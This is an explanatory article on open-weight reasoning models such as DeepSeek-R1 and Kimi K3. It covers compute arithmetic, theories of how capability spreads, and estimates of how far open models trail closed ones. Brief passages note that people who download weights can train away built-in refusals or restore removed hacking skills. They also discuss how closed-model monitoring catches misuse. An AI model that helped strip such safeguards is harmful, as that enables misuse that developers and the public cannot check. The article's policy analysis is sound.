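# Open reasoning models: can their effects on AI progress and safety be forecast?

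## What open reasoning models are and what forecasters ask about them

An open reasoning model is an AI language model that writes out its working before it answers, and whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was the first to draw attention far outside the field. Companies in China, Europe and the United States have since released many more, and by late 2026 the best of them came close, on some tests, to systems sold only as a service. A government may want to know how soon an ability that now exists in one company's data centre will be running on private machines. People who worry about the speed of AI development want to know whether strong free models lead the top companies to move faster. Answering these questions means making forecasts, which can now draw on almost two years of evidence.

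### Weights and who holds them

A language model is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. Training means running examples through the network and repeatedly adjusting the connections until the outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that the strength of each connection is a number, usually called a weight. Parameter means nearly the same thing, and developers give a model's size as its number of parameters. The weights hold what the model has learned, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open release. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone who has that file, the code to run it and enough hardware can use the model without the company that trained it. Copying the file costs almost nothing, whereas developing a leading system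 from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars by the Safety Report's estimate.

The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers, and users send text to the model and receive its output through a website or programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the training data and training code, so outsiders can study how the model was made and, if they can pay for the computing, repeat the work. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) gives Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and the Olmo series as examples of this rarer kind.

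Most of the famous "open" models are only open-weight. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but did not release the training data, so Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, decline to call it truly open source. Newspapers and the companies themselves use the term more loosely. Amazon's Ergo model, released in December 2026, carries the company's own licence, which KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes as generous but not open source. For forecasting, the distinction between closed and open-weight models matters most, because a developer loses control of a model once its weights are released, whatever the licence terms.

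A company that runs a closed model can monitor and filter requests, close accounts, and patch or withdraw the model if it finds a flaw. Google closed accounts after its analysts found government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries using its Gemini system, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #47*. Once people have downloaded an open model's weights, however, they can copy, alter, host and share the model where the developer cannot see it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes this point central to its case for care before release. The developer can delete the original download page or sue someone who breaks the licence, but existing copies will still work, and their owners can train away the refusals that the developer built in. Developers can therefore often correct for a bad forecast after launching a closed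 model, but mostly can't after releasing an open one.

People who can download a model may still be unable to run it. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters stored at four bits each, so its weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory can hold. The only machine listed with its model card (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*) is a Dell data-centre server with Nvidia's B300 chips. Most users of a model this size will rent it from a hosting company. Small models can run on much less powerful hardware. Within weeks of R1's release, Mercer and colleagues noted that hobbyists were already using a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, to run a small model trained on R1's outputs, though it produced barely one word per second.

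### What a reasoning model does

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answered that it was a sugar cube, then justified each line to fit (for example, a white cube looks dark in coffee). A reasoning model went through the riddle line by line and listed a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle as candidates. It ruled out the pencil and the candle because they have little to do with being up high, and answered that it was a coffee bean. The text it wrote before answering is its chain of thought.

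Developers get this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, the subjects in which reasoning models have improved most. Some chains of reasoning still wander or repeat themselves without making progress.

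Longer chains of reasoning take more computation. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token requires a full pass through the network. A common rule of thumb is that a pass takes two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture of experts, so each token takes about 74 billion operations. A direct answer of 200 tokens therefore takes roughly 1.5 × 10¹³ operations. Adding 10,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer raises the total to about 7.5 × 10¹⁴, roughly fifty times as much.

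Training is on a different scale altogether. The matching rule there is six operations per active parameter per token of training text, and DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

R1 would have to give the long answer more than four billion times to use that much. The developer pays for training once, while whoever runs the model pays for every answer. With an open-weight model, that is often someone the developer doesn't know.

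Models can do more when they use more computing to answer a question. R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, scored 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. When DeepSeek had it try each problem many times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 86.7%, with no change to the weights. Developers now let users choose how much computing a model uses. Kimi K3 has three effort settings, and Moonshot AI obtained all the scores it reports for the model at the highest one. Someone who downloads the model and runs it with less computing should expect weaker results. A forecast that open models will be able to do a task by spring therefore doesn't specify who will be able to afford to use them for it.

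### From o1 to R1, and the releases since

OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. It was closed, and users saw only a summary of its chain of thought. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which matched the full o1 on many mathematics and reasoning tests. R1 showed its whole chain of thought, and DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), described in some detail how the company trained the model with a mix of reinforcement learning and ordinary fine-tuning. R1 scored 9.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. That was the best score of any public system until OpenAI's o3-mini reached 13% at the end of January.

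DeepSeek built on earlier work to release an open rival only four months after o1-preview. It had released a strong general model, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024, and the Center for AI Safety points out that adding reasoning to V3 took little further computing. DeepSeek also benefited from knowing that the approach worked, which OpenAI had already demonstrated with o1.

Other developers released open reasoning models over the following months. Alibaba released Qwen3, whose largest version has 235 billion parameters, in April 2025. OpenAI released its own open-weight reasoning model, gpt-oss, that August. The largest releases came from Moonshot AI. Its Kimi K2 had a trillion parameters and used 32 billion of them at a time, according to CGTN's *China's Moonshot AI launches 1T-parameter model, open-sourced at release* (2025). The first version of K2 answered without a long chain of thought,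 and a "Thinking" version followed in November 2025. Moonshot later claimed that Kimi K2.6 beat two recent American models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on several benchmarks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026). The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and Kimi K3 surpassed it within weeks.

Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot published K3's weights with a technical report and some of its training software. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the new model's gains to a much larger round of reinforcement learning on top of K3, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that the weights were released. Amazon's Ergo came out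 on 1 December. The company calls it an "agentic reasoning model", meaning one that carries out long tasks with little supervision.

| Model | Developer | Weights released | Total parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion | Mercer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | CGTN |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | April 2026 | 1 trillion | SiliconANGLE |
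| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Lv |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Early November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | TechNode, Moonshot AI |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | KIberblick |

Moonshot offered K3 through its own service on 16 July with a promise to publish the weights, which it did eleven days later. Until then, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* pointed out, outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves. K3.1 Pro had a similar gap. Anyone who measures how quickly open models catch up has to decide whether to use the date the service launched or the date the weights were published.

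### Three forecasting questions

Forecasters ask how long open-weight models will take to catch up with the frontier, the highest capability of any publicly available model. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. People measure it by looking backward. If today's best open-weight model equals a closed model from four months ago, the lag is four months. Planners need the forward-looking lag, the time until open-weight models match today's best closed model. The two lags are equal only if the gap between open and closed developers stays constant. If closed developers make a sudden jump, the forward-looking lag grows, but backward measurements won't show the increase until open-weight models have caught up. *Open-weight models*, a collection of regular estimates by the research group Epoch AI, gives lags of about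 three to seven months, depending on the date and the skill.

The choice of test matters at least as much. When Amazon launched Ergo, it published scores for the model and its rivals (Amazon, 2026). On DeepSWE, a public programming test, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On Amazon's private benchmark of software tasks, which developers cannot train on because the questions are unpublished, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus scored 85.3. The private results should be treated with some caution, since Amazon chose the tasks and its own model scored highest among the open ones. But a forecaster who looked only at the DeepSWE scores would conclude that open models did not lag behind closed ones at all.

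Whether open release changes the pace of the frontier itself is a harder question, because answering it requires comparing what happened with a world in which the weights stayed private. Closed developers often adopt techniques from open models, and open developers learn from closed ones, according to the November update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). How much time this saves the leading developers is much less clear. OpenAI showed o3-mini in December 2024 and said it would launch around the end of January. It was released eleven days after R1, and both the Center for AI Safety and Mercer and colleagues described it as a response. R1 may have affected the price or the presentation, but since the launch was already planned, the timing alone is no evidence that R1 sped anything up.

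Forecasters also ask how open models affect harm and efforts to prevent it. Open-weight models spread power more widely and let outside researchers do safety work, but they also make some kinds of misuse harder to stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists these benefits and this risk. The quantity to forecast is marginal risk, the harm that an open-weight model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and other tools. Marginal risk can be small even for a very capable model if attackers already get what they need by tricking closed ones. Forecasters also need to estimate the preparation window, which is the time defenders have after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model and before it appears in an open-weight one. A three-month window is long enough to prepare some defences but far too short for others.

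Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that knowing how far open models lag behind closed ones answers few of forecasters' other questions. When it appeared in October 2026, it scored 55 on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and the next-best closed models had 53. A forecast of almost no lag on that index would have been right or nearly right. But Moonshot says it cut hacking data before it released the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so how much the model helps an attacker depends on how well that worked and on whether people who download it can train the skill back in. The score also doesn't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI brought forward their next models because of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

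## Theories of how capability spreads and what that does to the leaders

Several groups of researchers have modelled how an ability that only the richest developer can afford spreads to many people. Most of this work describes training on a small budget and discusses open weights late or not at all, so a forecaster has to adapt it to open models. It is still useful because each theory gives a reason why open models lag behind closed ones, and so a reason to expect the lag to grow, shrink or stay the same.

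### A lag worked out from budgets

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, started with the falling cost of training. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Chips did more operations per dollar, and better algorithms needed fewer operations. If a developer invests i dollars, the performance p of its model is

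p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h turns dollars into operations and f_a turns operations into performance. Both functions rise over time. A given level of performance therefore takes less and less money, which lets more developers reach it (the access effect). A given sum of money also buys more and more performance (the performance effect). The richest developer gains from this as much as anyone, so by the time smaller ones reach its old position it has usually moved on.

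Pilz and colleagues drew their curves without numbers, but a lag follows from them with a little arithmetic. Suppose a closed developer spends $100 million on a training run and an open one spends $10 million. They use the same chips and methods, and performance depends only on effective compute, meaning operations multiplied by how well the algorithms use them. If efficiency rises by a factor g each year, the open developer matches its rival's present model after τ years, when

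10 × g^τ = 100, so τ = ln 10 / ln g.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) puts hardware gains at 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic gains at 2.8-fold, so g is their product, 3.92. A tenfold difference in budgets then gives a lag of about 20 months, and a hundredfold difference would only double it.

Budgets rarely stand still, though. The same paper has the leaders' spending on compute growing 3.57-fold a year. Let the closed budget start R times larger and grow by a factor a each year, while the open budget grows by a factor b. After t years the two lags are

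forward-looking lag = [ln R + t ln(a/b)] / ln(gb)

backward-looking lag = [ln R + t ln(a/b)] / ln(ga).

With a tenfold difference at the start, they come out as follows, in months.

| Whose budget grows 3.57-fold a year | Backward-looking, now | Forward-looking, now | Backward-looking, in 3 years | Forward-looking, in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Both developers' | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
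| Only the closed developer's | 10 | 20 | 28 | 54 |

In the last row, the backward-looking lag understates the real wait by about half.

Epoch AI's estimates of the lag, three to seven months, are shorter than any in the table. If open and closed developers' budgets both grow at the leaders' pace, a lag that short implies that closed developers have only about two to five times the effective compute of the best open developers. If the true difference is larger, either open developers must be getting help that this calculation omits, such as distillation, or the tests must overstate how capable their models are.

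Pilz and colleagues also assumed at first that developers have only the models they train themselves, then pointed out that publishing weights breaks this assumption. Someone with no training budget gets a capability as soon as a developer that has it publishes the weights. The lag for open weights therefore depends on the best-funded developer still willing to release them, and one company's change of policy could suddenly lengthen it.

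*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a two-period economic model with an established developer, a customer that builds products on the developer's AI model, and a rival that arrives in the second period. Openness helps the customer adapt the established developer's AI model, but some of what the customer learns or builds also makes it easier to switch to the rival later. A company may therefore have good reason to release one model openly and keep the next closed.

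According to the efficiency account, leaders should keep investing as long as extra performance has value, because a larger budget keeps them ahead. They lose their advantage only near a ceiling, where further performance adds little. A lag that shrank for years while the gap in budgets widened would count against the theory, provided that the tests left plenty of room for improvement and the followers had not copied from the leaders.

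### Who gets the efficiency gains

The arithmetic uses the same g for both developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether that is realistic. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed the algorithmic improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Together, the improvements they tested produced less than a tenfold gain.

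They found much of the missing progress when they varied the size of the models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The team extrapolated that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more in larger training runs, so progress has been much slower than the headline figure for developers with small budgets. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year at the smaller developer's scale, the 20-month lag in the example would become 37 months.

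It is doubtful how far this applies to the leading open models. The experiments used models of up to 29 million parameters, more than 20,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-R1, and did not cover reinforcement learning. The companies that publish the largest open models also train at large scale, so the penalty probably falls harder on universities and hobbyists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another possible explanation, which is that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were making their runs larger. If compute stayed scarce, they might find ways to get more from small runs.

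Some gains also stay inside the company that made them. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), shared and proprietary techniques matter about equally in making models below the frontier more efficient. Those smaller models are the ones most people can run themselves, so the assumption of equal access to techniques looks weakest where open weights are most useful. A better test would measure how much capability rises over time at each of several fixed training budgets, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves for future work.

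### Why cheap models might catch up anyway

In the meek-models paper, Gundlach and colleagues argue that models trained on a small, fixed budget will end up almost as good as the most expensive ones. They measure quality by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of text (lower is better). Loss falls with effective compute C roughly as

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7. Because the exponent is small, halving the part above 1.7 takes almost 90 times as much compute.

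Now let two developers start with $1,000 each, which buys about 10²⁰ operations. The "meek" developer never spends more, so its effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year through better chips and algorithms. The leader also raises its spending, and its effective compute grows 14-fold. Writing A for 1070, α for 0.155 and C₀ for the starting compute, the difference in loss after t years is

A(3.92^t × C₀)^(−α) − A(14^t × C₀)^(−α).

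Both terms shrink towards zero, but the leader's shrinks faster, so the difference first grows and then fades. It peaks at

t = [1 / (α ln g_i)] × ln[ln(g_h g_alg g_i) / ln(g_h g_alg)],

where g_h, g_alg and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment. With the values above, the peak comes after 3.3 years. The leader is then spending about 70 times as much as the meek developer, and the difference in loss is 0.20, which means its model typically gives the correct next token about 22% more probability. After ten years the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much for a difference of only 0.09. After twenty years the difference is 0.01.

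But the growth rates that shrink this difference in loss also lengthen the lag in time. After ten years, the two developers' models would predict text almost equally well, yet the meek developer would need another nine years to match the model the leader has at that point. A forecaster could therefore be right to say either that cheap models are converging on expensive ones in loss or that they are falling further behind in time.

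Test scores follow a similar course. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve linking loss to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The leader's advantage in scores starts small, grows large, then shrinks again. The advantage lasts longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row.

The paper's own data gave mixed support, and it describes the evidence as inconclusive. On a harder version of MMLU, the best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens converged quickly with the best models at any price. But the gap was widest in 2023 and 2024, earlier than the paper's training model had forecast. With parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap between small and large models stayed constant or grew.

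The argument implies that spending more on frontier models gives a developer a lead that shrinks over time. A persistent, widening gap between expensive and cheap models on tests with a maximum score would be evidence against this, provided the cheap models were still gaining effective compute. A more basic worry is that the argument assumes every model learns to predict the same body of human text, whereas reinforcement learning trains reasoning models on their own attempts at problems. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their result holds for models trained this way.

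### Measures that converge and measures that don't

Three of the same researchers returned to the question with new colleagues. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, asked which measures of performance would show convergence. Let P(C) be any measure that never falls as effective compute rises. They call it "meek" if, for any two growth factors b > a > 1,

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t increases,

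and "mighty" if some difference remains. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, since both models eventually crowd up against it. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, given a mild condition on how smoothly it grows. Taking the logarithm of compute once still leaves two quantities that pull apart, t log b and t log a. Taking it again leaves a constant difference, which is why log log C marks the boundary.

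The same ability can fall on either side of that boundary, depending on how one measures it. If a model has the same small chance ε of failing at every step of a long task, it has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69/ε steps without failing. That is 69 steps for a model that fails at 1% of steps and 690 for one that fails at 0.1%. The second model can handle tasks ten times as long, even though the two score 99% and 99.9% on a test of single steps, which most people would call a tie. Someone who checks a coding model's work every few minutes may hardly notice the difference, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wants to leave the model running overnight.

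Fogelson and colleagues illustrated this with the time horizon used by the research group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They assumed that it doubles every seven months at the frontier. They then imagined a developer that had GPT-4's effective compute in March 2023 and never raised its budget. Such a developer moves along the frontier's path at 0.55 times the speed:

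meek(t) = frontier(0.55t).

By December 2026, a developer on a fixed budget would have reached the frontier of about April 2025. Its backward-looking lag would be 20 months and its forward-looking lag about three years, and its models would manage tasks about a seventh as long as those frontier models could. The curves are stylised, and real open-weight models trail by much less on most measures. This smaller gap is fairly good evidence that their developers have raised their budgets or had outside help, but weak evidence about whether a developer on a truly fixed budget can keep up.

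For safety, a lot depends on whether harm begins at a threshold of capability. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through a key step in making a weapon, further improvement may add little danger. The efficiency theories imply that cheaper models will later reach the same threshold, which ends the time to prepare even if the leaders keep improving. Other harms, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit, have no such limit. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models for defence, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do, but they doubt this would work as well in biology, where attack may be easier than defence.

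The framework is better at explaining why measured lags differ than at predicting any one of them. It describes the very long run and allows for leaders pulling ahead for years first. Secret techniques and gains that favour large runs would delay convergence on meek measures but not prevent it, as long as some progress reaches everyone. This makes the theory hard to refute. The best evidence against it would be a test with a maximum score on which the gap between leading and cheap models peaked, then stayed open for years while the cheap models' effective compute kept rising.

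The prediction about investment is easier to check. If it is right, leaders will continue to raise their spending where customers keep paying for better performance, such as the ability to complete longer tasks, and lose pricing power where a good enough answer is all customers need.

### The cost of running what one has downloaded

The meek-models paper separately considers a user who runs finished models on a budget of one cent per million tokens. Gundlach and colleagues assume that running costs fall ninefold a year, the slowest available estimate, so the user can run a model nine times larger each year. Larger models also need more training data, so a model ten times the size corresponds to about a hundred times the training compute. The user therefore catches up much faster than a developer with a fixed training budget, and stops only when able to run the best model available.

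That calculation covers the price of a token, but a long chain of thought can make an answer roughly fifty times more expensive, as in the earlier example. If costs fall ninefold a year, a user who can only just afford a direct answer today must wait ln 50 / ln 9 ≈ 1.8 years to afford a reasoned answer from the same model. So even if an open model matches a closed one within months, some users may not be able to afford its full reasoning until about two years later. A hospital or a government that can pay for the hardware would not have to wait.

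Richer users can always let a model think for longer, but Fogelson and colleagues find little sign that this gives them a permanent lead on ordinary tests. When a model tries a problem k times and a checker picks out any correct answer, the pass rate often follows

ln(pass rate) ≈ a × k^b,

with a and b both negative. Suppose a is −1.6 and b is −0.5 (numbers chosen only for illustration). A user who can afford 100 attempts then succeeds 85% of the time, and one who can afford 10,000 succeeds 98% of the time. If both get a hundred times more compute, they reach 98% and 99.8%.

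The richer user can also spend the money on more tasks rather than more attempts at each one. Publishing the weights gives everyone the same model, but users with more computing power can run more copies at once. A person with a single dangerous question needs few tokens, so open weights may help him almost as much as they would help a large organisation. An attacker who wants to search thousands of programs for flaws needs a lot of hardware or the money to rent it. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much economic advantage comes from running more copies and how training and running budgets combine, so nobody yet has a full formula for how far an open reasoning model lags in use.

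### What open rivals do to the leaders' returns

The theories so far take the leaders' spending as given. Open models might change it by taking their customers. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied this with weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. In their theory, each buyer weighs capability against price, with some random variation in taste. Model i's share of the market is

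s_i = (k_i Ψ_i)^θ / Σ(k_m Ψ_m)^θ,

where k is capability relative to the frontier, Ψ falls as the price rises, and θ measures how strongly buyers respond to capability. The sum runs over all the alternatives, including an open-weight model sold at the cost of running it.

A model's weights do not wear out, so in this theory it loses share because the alternatives get better or cheaper. If rivals keep pace with a frontier that advances at rate g_A, an unchanged model loses share at rate θ(1 − s_i)g_A. Even if every closed developer stopped improving, each would lose share at rate θs₀g_A, where s₀ is the open alternative's share.

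The first formula fit the data well. With θ at 2.74 and the frontier advancing 1.03 units a year (a unit is one standard deviation of capability across the models on sale), it predicts that a model loses 2.78 log points of share in a year. A separate accounting of who gained the lost share gave 2.56. A typical frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of what it lost. The formula predicted roughly how fast models lost share in most of the twelve kinds of use examined, but not in translation, where shares did not fall. OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, and large companies with long contracts probably switch more slowly.

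The estimate for open weights is less certain. Between early 2024 and May 2026, the best open model went from 0.76 units behind the frontier to 0.39. When Zhang and colleagues put that change into their equations, s₀ rose from 0.19 to 0.39, and the share that a closed developer would lose in a year if it did not improve rose from 41% to 66% (0.53 to 1.09 log points).

However, the 0.39 share was calculated from the equations, not observed. In the data, s₀ covers free services, models that could not be matched to test results, and a long tail of small models, while many well-known open models count as ordinary paid rivals. The measured s₀ fell after May 2025, from 27% to 15%. The doubling of pressure is best read as a thought experiment about a stronger open alternative.

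More pressure could make the leaders invest either more or less. With prices fixed, a better rival reduces the extra profit from improving one's own model whenever that model's market share is below 68%, as it was for every model in the estimates. This gives companies a reason to invest less. But small leads are also very valuable. A company with 27% of the market would have 46% if it moved 0.3 units ahead of its equals, and 14% if it fell 0.3 units behind. A company therefore does better to jump ahead or drop back than to keep level.

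The paper models this as a game between two identical companies. Each month, each company either pays to release a model at the current frontier or keeps its old one. If a release costs 0.4–0.8% of the market's yearly revenue, each company releases four to six times a year, a month or two after its rival. At 4–6% of revenue, each releases little more than once a year. At 1–3%, the companies' best responses to each other cycle indefinitely.

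The game can't be used to tell whether open models speed up research, because it assumes that the frontier advances at a fixed rate whatever the companies do and that the open alternative keeps a fixed strength relative to it. It shows only when companies would launch models, which helps in interpreting a launch that soon follows an open release.

A collapse in a model's market share does not prove that investment has stopped paying off. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale at the end earned only 8% less in dollars. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, its earnings would have fallen by 67–78%. Developers also carry data, methods and infrastructure into their next models, and the lead these give them fades far more slowly than a single model's earnings. Open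 rivals could therefore quickly reduce what a company earns from one model while it still has good reason to train another.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that companies invest less in capability than would be best for society, and that stronger open models widen the shortfall. They count profits and buyers' gains but leave out accidents and misuse.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race in which all the companies share the danger and openness can slow them down. If every company publishes every finding immediately, they all work from the same frontier, and each of N companies has a 1/N chance of winning however hard it works. None of them gains an advantage by hurrying. In an example with three companies, full publication cuts the share of effort going to capability research to 0.06%, the level they would choose if they decided together. Removing the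 contest alone would leave it at 0.33%. Delaying publication restores part of the race because it gives the publisher a head start, and keeping research private also restores part of it.

That is far from current practice, in which some companies publish weights and the leading closed ones keep their best methods secret. A leader still gains from staying ahead when a follower releases its model, so the theory gives no reason to expect the slowdown from releases like R1 or Kimi K3. Evidence that companies kept racing as hard as before after truly pooling their findings would count against the theory.

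The demand model would be less plausible if closed models lost market share no faster in the uses where open models had improved most than in other uses. If leaders repeatedly raised their research budgets above existing plans after strong open releases, and market growth could not explain the increases, that would weaken the model's claim that rivals reduce leaders' incentive to improve.

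## How far open models trail the frontier

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trailed the frontier in 2026 range from about five weeks to ten months. Most evaluators looked at the same few models. Their estimates differ because they chose different tests and converted scores into dates differently.

### From test scores to months

To measure a lag in general capability, one first needs a single scale for all models. No one test can supply it. An exam that was hard in 2023 is too easy to separate the models of 2026, and few models have taken every test. The framework in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets round this by fitting many tests together, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) works in the same way. The idea comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model i has a capability θ, and each benchmark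 b has a difficulty d and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability:

predicted score = σ(a_b × (θ_i − d_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the values of θ, d and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Only the differences between the resulting scores are meaningful. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

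Epoch AI converted scores into a time lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, and the published figure is the average over all the days.

On 28 May, for example, Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model on the index, with 151.6 points. GPT-5 had 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google launched on 18 November 2025, had 153.5. If these were the only models and their scores were exact, K2.6 would last have matched the frontier on 17 November, 192 days earlier.

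The scores are imprecise, though, and K2.6's could plausibly lie anywhere from 148.4 to 159.3. To account for this, Epoch AI used a method called a paired bootstrap. It drew many random samples from the benchmark results, with some results repeated and others left out, and refitted the whole index each time. It always compared two models' scores from the same draw, because an unusual set of results may raise or lower both together. Epoch AI counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the draws.

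This rule is generous, because an open-weight model can lose 94 comparisons out of 100 and still count as level. The average lag under this rule was four months. It was six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, as in the example above. A planner can use the shorter figure to estimate when an open-weight model might plausibly have caught up, and the longer one to estimate when it probably had.

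Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate covered January 2023 to October 2025 and gave a lag of three months (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). For that estimate, Epoch AI measured the lag at each level of capability instead of on each day, as the time between a closed model reaching the level and an open one reaching it. Since the method changed and the earlier interval easily includes four months, the two figures are weak evidence that open models fell further behind. The average gap in points also barely changed, from 7 to 8. If the old rule of thumb about time horizons still holds, an 8-point gap means that the best open-weight models could manage tasks about a third as long as the best closed models could.

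### Why the lag grows between releases

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses another index, which Artificial Analysis built with item response theory to compare models released years apart. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights came out to the first day a public closed model had matched or beaten its score. This is essentially Epoch AI's stricter rule, applied only on release days.

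Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot AI published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag was then 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since.

In symbols, the backward-looking lag on day t is

B(t) = t − T(S(t)),

where S(t) is the best open-weight score so far and T(S) is the date a closed model first reached that score. Between open releases S(t) stays fixed, so B grows by one day every day. It falls when a better open-weight model comes out.

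Kimi K3 shows how large these swings can be. It was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July, and K3.1 Pro's weights followed 100 days later. If no other open-weight model beat K3 on this index in between, the lag grew to 195 days, then fell to 64 with K3.1 Pro's release. The average lag over those 100 days would have been about 145 days. Measurements taken only on release days therefore tend to give a shorter lag than Epoch AI's average over every day, typically by about half the time between releases.

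People watching the news tend to see a trend in these swings. By October, some in China were asking whether the country's models were finished, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary published just after K3.1 Pro's launch. Chinese companies had released only small, fast models since late July, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had launched major ones. Artificial Analysis then said that K3.1 Pro's weights would cut the gap on its main index from 12 points to 3. In July, thezvi had described this pattern in *On Kimi K3*, saying that China looks one day further behind for every day without a new Chinese model, until the next release.

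The lag also depends on which start and end dates are used. Willison recorded that K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, when it was only 52 days behind. That figure is better for judging how good Moonshot is at building models, while the 64-day figure is better for anything that depends on people having the weights.

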